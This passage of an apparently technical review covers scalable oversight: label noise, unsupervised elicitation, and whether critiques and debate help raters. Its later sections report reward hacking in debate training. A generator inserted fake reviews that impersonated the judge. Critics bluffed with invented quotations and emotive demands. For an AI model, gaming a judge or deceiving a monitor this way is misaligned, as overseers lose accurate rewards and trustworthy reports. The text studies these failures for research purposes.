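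The weak labels in this experiment were well above chance, but the earlier result lets us estimate the value of labels closer to it. When a share $e$ of labels are wrong at random, training needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many, so each label is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a correct one. A weak label that costs a tenth as much as a correct one is therefore worth buying only if $(1-2e)^2$ exceeds 0.1, which requires an accuracy above about 66 percent. If a correct label costs a dollar, a 10-cent label with 60 percent accuracy is worth 4 cents. At 50 percent accuracy, the label is worth nothing, and it does harm if raters share a cue.

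Under this formula, mixing the two kinds of label would never help, because whichever kind gives more information per dollar would be the better choice at every budget. Mallen and Belrose found that mixing did help at middling budgets. In their account, after enough weak labels the model has learned most of what those labels can teach, and the next dollar is better spent on the other kind. One would expect this if the errors in the weak labels were partly systematic, because more labels from the same source would then repeat the same errors.

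A developer who stops collecting chance-level labels on hard comparisons could spend the savings on expert judgments of some of the same items. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the items where the model was least certain, which gave 79 percent at $257 instead of 77 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing items this way backfires when raters are guessing, but it is safer with experts, provided they can judge the items selected.

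### Training without human labels

If easy examples mostly bring out what a model already knows, perhaps human labels are unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. They score a set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \, P(D) - I(D)$$

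$P(D)$ measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose one pair of statements compares honesty with lying, with each statement calling a different one more harmless, and a second pair does the same for writing correct code and cheating on the code's tests. The labels are easy to predict from each other if they favor honesty and correct code, but not if they favor honesty and cheating.

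The search typically begins with eight random labels. At each step, the method picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

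One of their tests comes very close to a chance-level comparison. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. The researchers chose it because models do it much better than people, not because they wanted a better way to do it. Five people were right 60 percent of the time on the test examples and 53.8 percent on the 48 examples meant for training, which is not clearly better than guessing. The unsupervised method reached 79.7 percent, almost the same as the 80.5 percent from training on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Training on the human labels did not bring out this ability.

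The researchers then used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with 5,000 comparisons and no human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored the resulting assistant as highly, on average, as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Because a reward model did the scoring, these results don't show that the assistant's answers were correct on questions people can't judge.

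*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. A large model can fit almost any set of labels, so the data alone don't determine which rule it should learn. Preferring the most coherent behavior amounts to choosing the rule that the pretrained model can describe most briefly, and a pretrained model is a good guide because it has learned from so much text. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compared the method with simpler ones to find which parts mattered. One simpler method, which repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own previous labels, produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

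The most coherent rule may still not be the one the developer wants. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested their method on a task where the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. A rule that is coherent but wrong is more worrying. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from 2023, proves that for one leading earlier method, arbitrary features satisfy the consistency conditions just as well as knowledge does. In its experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

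In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods under harder conditions. They added a remark to pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, saying that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model. On statements by politicians and other public figures, almost every method sorted by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

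The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of arithmetic solutions and contested political claims, they were about as confident on the claims, which have no agreed answer, as on the arithmetic. A developer therefore can't rely on these methods to flag the items they can't judge. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods where they have no labels to check the results. The tests were limited because the models answered without reasoning first and the researchers did not fine-tune them.

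### Correct, or correct-looking

Canavan and colleagues tested an easy-to-hard method too. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the harder tasks. The classifier also followed political leaning instead of accuracy. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so the easy data could not have trained the classifier to ignore it.

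The same gap exists in preference training. Suppose that in every easy comparison the correct response is also the more convincing one, and raters choose it 95 percent of the time. In the two-weight model, with $w_c$ now the weight on being convincing, these choices determine only the sum of the weights:

$$w_q + w_c = 2.94$$

A reward model that puts all its weight on correctness fits the labels exactly as well as one that puts it all on being convincing. The two also perform equally well on any number of new easy comparisons. On a hard item where the wrong response is more convincing, the first model scores the correct response 2.94 higher, and the second scores the wrong one higher by the same margin.

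The developer can fix this for a particular cue, such as confidence. If the easy data include pairs of a tentative correct answer and a confident wrong one, and raters still choose the correct answer 95 percent of the time, then $w_q - w_c$ is also 2.94, so the weight on confidence must be zero. But this works only for cues that somebody has thought of. The developer can't use easy items to separate looking correct to a rater from being correct, because an item is easy when the answer that looks correct to raters usually is correct.

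Raters' occasional mistakes on easy items make the problem slightly worse. If raters are wrong on 5 percent of easy comparisons in a predictable way, a reward model that learns correctness can't predict those labels, so its average loss is about 0.20. A model that learns to imitate the raters, including their mistakes, can get its loss close to zero. Training therefore favors imitation over correctness. Gold labels, which are practical to obtain for easy items, remove this advantage, but both rules then fit the labels equally well.

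When two rules fit the training data equally well, the pretrained model adopts whichever it learns more readily. Burns and colleagues discuss the worry that a model will learn to predict what a person would say, an outcome known as the human simulator. Encouragingly, they found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. However, the supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may be unfamiliar to a larger one. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably understand human behavior well, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate.

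A reward model trained on easy items may have learned to prefer correct answers or merely convincing ones. Testing which it learned requires items where raters tend to choose the wrong response but the developer has gold labels. The hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study and the timed QuALITY questions are roughly of this kind. On such items, a model that learned correctness should prefer the right answers, and one that learned to look for convincing answers should prefer the wrong ones. A developer who drops chance-level comparisons could run this test before training the policy on hard prompts.

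Passing the test would still prove little about items that nobody can label, because a model could have learned to match the experts' judgment instead of the truth. Unless critiques or debate can make raters better at judging those items, relying on extrapolation means assuming, without being able to check, that the model learned the right thing.

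## Whether critiques and debate lift raters above chance

A developer can help raters judge hard comparisons instead of dropping them or relying on what a model learned from easy ones. The help usually comes from other language models. A model can write a critique that points out a flaw in a response. In consultancy, one model argues for one of the two responses and the rater can ask it questions. In debate, two models each argue to the rater for a different response. The largest gains have come when the rater lacked evidence that someone else could supply. Much less is known about how well these methods help raters who have all the evidence and still cannot follow it.

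### What each kind of help adds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a hard item in which people had to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. According to one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. According to the other, the government funded exploratory research into such flights and dropped it after concluding that they were not viable. Someone who doesn't know whether supersonic airliners ever carried passengers has little basis for choosing.

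A rater given a critique sees the same two statements and a remark about one of them, such as "Concorde flew paying passengers from 1976, so supersonic travel was possible." Checking whether the remark is true and relevant may be easier than thinking of it.

With consultancy, the rater reads a case for only one statement. Researchers usually pick that statement at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half of the time. Suppose raters accept a share $a$ of the consultant's correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Then

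$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

A persuasive consultant increases both the share of raters who accept its answer when it is right ($a$) and the share who accept it when it is wrong ($b$), but accuracy improves only if $a$ exceeds $b$. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were unsure of their own view. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. If the same holds for items where raters perform at chance, $a$ equals $b$ and consultancy leaves accuracy at 50 percent.

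In a debate, the rater reads the arguments for both sides. On this item, one debater cited Concorde's entry into service and a 1973 ban on supersonic flights over American territory. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A rater who believes what the first debater said about Concorde can see that this reply fails.

The two-weight rater model from earlier shows what debate could change. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the persuasive strength of the cases for A and B, and $w_s$ the weight that raters give it:

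$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(w_q\,q + w_s\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

A consultant who argues for A adds only $s_A$. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the two strengths should be similar and largely cancel, but this only returns the rater to 50 percent. To do better, the rater has to learn something that raises $w_q$, the weight on correctness, or the correct side has to be easier to argue. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, relied on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

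(This item also has a questionable gold label. The United States really did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971, so the "false" statement is partly right. By the first debater's own dates, the ban also came three years before Concorde entered service. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked the pairs.)

### Experiments from 2022 to 2025

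In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to look for flaws in summaries. People who could read a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and the gain was similar for flaws that writers had planted to mislead them. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better choices between responses, because both may have flaws and the rater still has to weigh them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which critiques also helped people find bugs in model-written code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

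In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions with four options while chatting with an unreliable assistant. Accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent on exam questions, and from 49 to 77 percent on questions about a long story, answered under a five-minute limit. The assistant alone reached at most 66 and 67 percent on the two tasks, so people did more than copy it. But each result comes from only four people, who saw the correct answer after every question and whose accuracy started well above chance (25 percent).

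The first tests of debate with similar reading questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Quotations that writers had picked to support each answer raised accuracy, but adding the writers' arguments did not raise it further. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), raters had five minutes and could also read counter-arguments. They were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for raters who saw only the story and the quotations.

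Debate did better when raters could not read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued over such questions using short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In 91 percent of debates, the rater's initial estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so the questions were chance-level items for these raters. Raters were 84 percent accurate with debate and 74 percent accurate with consultancy. In about half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, the two methods did equally well.

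Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text, and found that debates between language models improved the accuracy of both people and weaker AI judges. More persuasive debaters raised it further. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that both human and AI judges assessed factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change more accurately with debate than with consultancy.

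Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debaters helped partly by finding evidence. Raters who are at chance because they haven't seen the story need the right quotation, but those who have read a whole proof without understanding it aren't missing any text that a debater could quote.

### Carro and colleagues' experiment with 507 people

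Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements rather than hiding a text. The statements covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers told the 507 participants, spread over five experiments, not to look anything up.

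People first gave their view on a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers wanted about as many people with a false general belief as with a true one, so that a group couldn't score well just because most of its members already knew the subject. Where recruitment was uneven, they removed surplus responses at random.

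| Experiment | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Because people started below 50 percent, guessing again would also have improved their accuracy, but it would have produced about 1.4 corrections for every new mistake. The actual ratio was almost five to one, so people probably learned something from the debates.

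The test compares people with their own earlier answers, not with chance. It shows that debate made these raters better, but does not establish that it lifted them above chance. With 92 people, the 95 percent interval around 57.6 percent runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes 50 percent.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised confidence more than debate did. The rater model predicts this result when raters hear a persuasive case they cannot check. The comparison between the methods is less clear than it appears in the table, because 60 percent of the consultancy group started with a true general belief, compared with 51 percent of the debate group. The 9-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The stronger evidence for debate is that accuracy improved in the debate group but not in the consultancy group.

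Debate helped most among people who started with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment in the table's last row tested whether a correction carries over to a second question. For example, someone who has read the debate about the 1970s ban might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4 percent, not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this accuracy is close to the 57.6 percent in the main experiment. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the data are also compatible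 with a substantial loss.

The highest accuracy came from combining judgments. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, formed 72 groups of three after the fact, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent afterward. Plain majority voting reached 62.5 percent. Individuals in the same experiments were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. Three independent people with that accuracy would reach 63 percent by majority vote, so the groups' gain over individuals is about what voting alone should add.

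Voting did not overcome a false belief that most of a group shared. With weighted votes, groups were right 86 percent of the time when most members had started with a true general belief, and 44 percent of the time otherwise. Discussion did not improve accuracy in a separate experiment, where people talked in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after, but their confidence rose by 5 points.

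### How far 57.6 percent is from a usable label

If the remaining errors are random, the earlier formulas for flipped labels show what these accuracies are worth in training.

| Source of the label | Accuracy | Best margin | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person after a debate | 57.6% | 0.31 | 43 times |
| Three people after a debate, weighted vote | 65.3% | 0.63 | 11 times |
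| People at least 85 percent confident after a debate | 75.0% | 1.10 | 4 times |
| One person after a debate about a hidden story, with human debaters | 84% | 1.66 | 2.2 times |

A label with 57.6 percent accuracy is better than a coin flip, but the rater has to read up to 600 words of debate to give it. A correct expert label is a better purchase if it costs less than 43 times as much. The weighted vote needs fewer labels, but each requires three people, so it takes about 32 judgments to match one correct label.

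Keeping only confident judgments looks more promising. In pooled data from two of the experiments, accuracy rose from 61 percent for all judgments to 75 percent for those with confidence of at least 85. But that threshold kept only 28 percent of the judgments. The discarded judgments probably covered many of the hardest items, so the developer may end up with good labels for moderately hard comparisons and none for the ones that debate was meant to help with.

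The calculation is also optimistic because people with a false general belief tended to make the same mistakes, and collecting more labels does not cancel shared errors.

### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so the debates had little to add. When the researchers instructed the judges to hold true or false general beliefs, which brought average accuracy close to 50 percent, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly but not the other three large models.

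Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer, a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it would not have chosen, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in experiments that assign the wrong side half the time.

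The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known answers. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed some of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | AI judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself, consultancy → debate |
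|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 122 billion | Qwen, 35 billion | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen, 35 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic said instead of checking it. These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the first Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points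 with a simpler prompt.

Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers more often. In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

Judges did not need the full debate. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, those who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole exchange. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not give the same benefit as the critic, so the benefit came from an independent check and not merely from more text. A developer collecting labels could therefore save most of the cost by buying one critique per answer.

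The first condition is hard to meet on the items where raters most need help. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of machine learning proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their judgments. They also favored specific, conventional and clearly described procedures, even when those features contained the flaw. A critic with these tendencies may push the rater further toward the wrong proposal. Real proposals would be harder to judge, since they can have several weaknesses and come without a corrected copy for comparison.

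### Letting the advocates change their minds

Debaters normally must defend the same side until the end, even if the opponent has convinced them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They used 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. In each of up to five rounds, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge then read the exchange and gave a final answer.

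On the supersonic item, the crux would be whether any airline had ever flown passengers at supersonic speed. A model that had assumed none had could concede once the other model mentioned Concorde, while a debater would have to keep arguing.

The judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with debate, averaged over 12 combinations of models and tests. Without help they were right about 20 percent of the time. When they read arguments from two models that did not interact, they were right 57.0 percent of the time, so debate was worse than no interaction on these questions. The method helped weak judges most, and a stronger judge did slightly better with debate.

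But the judge contributed almost nothing, because the two models came to agree on at least 96 percent of the questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore came from cases where the initially correct model gave in, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time before any discussion, so a developer who knew which model that was could have done slightly better by using its initial answers.

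Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, in which case collaboration can spare the judge from deciding an argument it cannot follow. But if the models are not honest, a false agreement is more dangerous than an open dispute, because the rater loses the main warning that something may be wrong.

### Importing the assistant's errors

A rater who always follows an AI assistant is exactly as accurate as the assistant. The labels would then in effect be the assistant's, and any mistake it makes regularly would recur across raters as a pattern the reward model can learn. The risk is greatest on chance-level items, where raters cannot notice the mistake on their own. If the assistant comes from the same model family as the policy, it may also miss the same flaws as the policy.

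In the three pairings where debate worked, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. The judges checked the critic's claims, but their labels were only about as good as the critic's. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models recognize flaws they don't explain in their critiques, so raters may not get all the relevant information the model has.

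People can use an assistant without copying its answers. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants working with an assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone. They learned to trust it on facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers were consistent. But they got feedback after every question, which raters would not get on comparisons they can't solve.

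A developer can test for the problem beforehand. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge alone, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. For human raters, this would require a sample of hard items with gold labels and some deliberately false critiques. Raters who accept the false critiques as readily as the true ones are not checking them. The test protects only against errors like those in the sample. Also, none of the experiments in this section used a critic trained to persuade raters.

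### Arguments too long to check

A second objection applies even when the honest debater is capable. Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a proof of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step. If the opponent challenges a step at random, 99 times out of 100 the rater will see a valid step and conclude that the challenge failed. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since producing a tangled argument can be much easier than finding its flaw.

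We can learn little about this danger from the human experiments because their arguments were short. Michael and colleagues limited debaters to 750 characters per turn, and Carro and colleagues to 100 words. A debater can settle some disputes by stating one fact, such as Concorde's first commercial flight, but may need more than a sentence to show a flaw in a long proof.

One response is to change the rules of debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second model can express doubt without naming the faulty step. Their result is theoretical, depends on assumptions about the arguments, and does not yet show that people can judge such debates.

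Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose replacing the judgment of a whole argument with a series of small checks. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. The rater accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. If each check catches a false claim with probability at least $d$, and the rater chooses the checks independently and performs them correctly, the chance that a false claim passes $k$ checks is at most

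$$(1-d)^k$$

This approach works better when an error spreads widely, as it does in matrix multiplication. To test whether $AB = C$, the rater can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half of the time, so a false claim survives five such tests at most about 3 percent of the time. In the 100-step proof, the error is in only one step, so a rater who picks steps at random would have to check 95 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

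Splitting a claim into several checks gives the rater more chances to make a mistake. If a rater gets each check right 95 percent of the time, a true claim passes five checks only about 77 percent of the time. Small checks are worthwhile when they are so much easier than one large check that the rater makes fewer mistakes overall. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out when this holds, but they assume rather than measure how difficult the checks are for people, and they have tested the procedure only with language models. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each person judged a single step of an argument. People caught some of the invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

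## Training on judgements made with the help of debate

The debate experiments described so far tested how well a judge can assess a fixed set of responses, but training changes the responses. Even if debate makes the labels on the current responses more accurate, the policy then learns to write whatever the assisted judge accepts, including mistakes that neither the critic nor the judge catches.

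Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts. In another 5 percent, it makes a mistake that the critic misses and the judge accepts. In the other 94 percent, the critic finds the mistake and the judge rejects the answer, so the judge is right on 95 percent of the attempts. The developer then trains the policy with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of each accepted answer, relative to a rejected one, by $e^5$, or about 148. The trained policy solves the problem in 15 percent of its attempts and gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts in another 75 percent. The judge's accuracy has fallen to 25 percent, although neither the critic nor the judge has changed.

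A critic that trains alongside the policy might learn to catch the new mistakes. But the critic's reward comes from the same judge, so it can also learn to mislead the judge.

### Debaters who defend an assigned answer

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories from QuALITY that an AI judge could not see. One copy of the model defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The researchers then used a version of DPO to train the model toward speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The reward did not depend on which side was right.

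Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, while training a consultant did not raise it. Refutation seems to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77 percent of the time with debate, 75 percent with two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 68 percent with a single consultant. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, which gave the judge more of the evidence it lacked.

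Because one debater in each pair had to defend the wrong answer, the experiment could not test whether debate makes a policy's own answers more accurate.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Each round of their debate has four steps:

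1. The generator reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The AI judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. With six of the eight votes, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

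One policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the generator and the critic and learns from both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and doesn't change during training. On its own, the judge solves 67 percent of the unseen problems correctly. The policy's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon rises above it.

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and all have reference answers. Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run where a program checked answers against them and set the reward.

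| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the checking program, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 percent. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

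The larger difference came after the peak. Accuracy without a critic fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than the 2 points.

### How well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth

Accuracy is a poor measure of this judge because the policy solves most of the problems. If 74 percent of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts 95 percent of them at random, it is right 72 percent of the time without distinguishing right from wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the judge's verdict and the gold label. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the formula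 can be written as

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often has an MCC of 0.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer.

The generator's solutions help explain the decline. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did later. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

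In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the typing left after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The real judge accepted the generator's solution, which included imaginary reviews in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge praised the logic.

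The generator did not develop these tricks when it trained with a critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this rarely worked. In one case, it pointed out that a solution's minimum depended on a value that no positive numbers could produce, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

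### Word limits on the critic

Critiques in these runs were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no such limit.

In preliminary runs without limits on the critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer objections, and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that a judge who rejects nearly everything gives correct and wrong solutions almost the same reward, so the generator has little to learn from.

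Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrain the debaters. A word limit is a crude restraint because it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle mistake in detail.

The limits did not make the critic honest. In most runs, its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward rises only when the judge votes against the generator, so it rarely did so late in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, since the developer will deploy only the generator's first answer, but they were disappointed by how often it relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against the solution.

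In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using gold labels. It learned to classify solutions fairly well when they rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to that verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

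The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than fifty words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems on its own, and its evaluations diverged from the truth faster, even with a critic. The critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

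Adding a third turn, in which the generator replied to the critique, raised the policy's accuracy to nearly the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. The reply did not help with the normal judge, whose performance was already holding up.

In a preliminary experiment without a critic, the policy hacked the reward faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. A forced choice also rewards one solution even if both are wrong, as they often will be on the hardest problems.

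### Why another critic fooled its judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The generator's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

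These two results are compatible. If a judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, it misjudges most correct solutions, but the reward still favors being correct.

Several differences could explain why one judge held up and the other did not.

- **Difficulty of the problems.** Wells and colleagues' starting policy could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this led them to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. If 95 percent of solutions are correct, a critic that raises only valid objections can win at most 5 percent of the time, so it has a lot to gain from bluffing. If 70 percent are correct, it can win up to 30 percent honestly.
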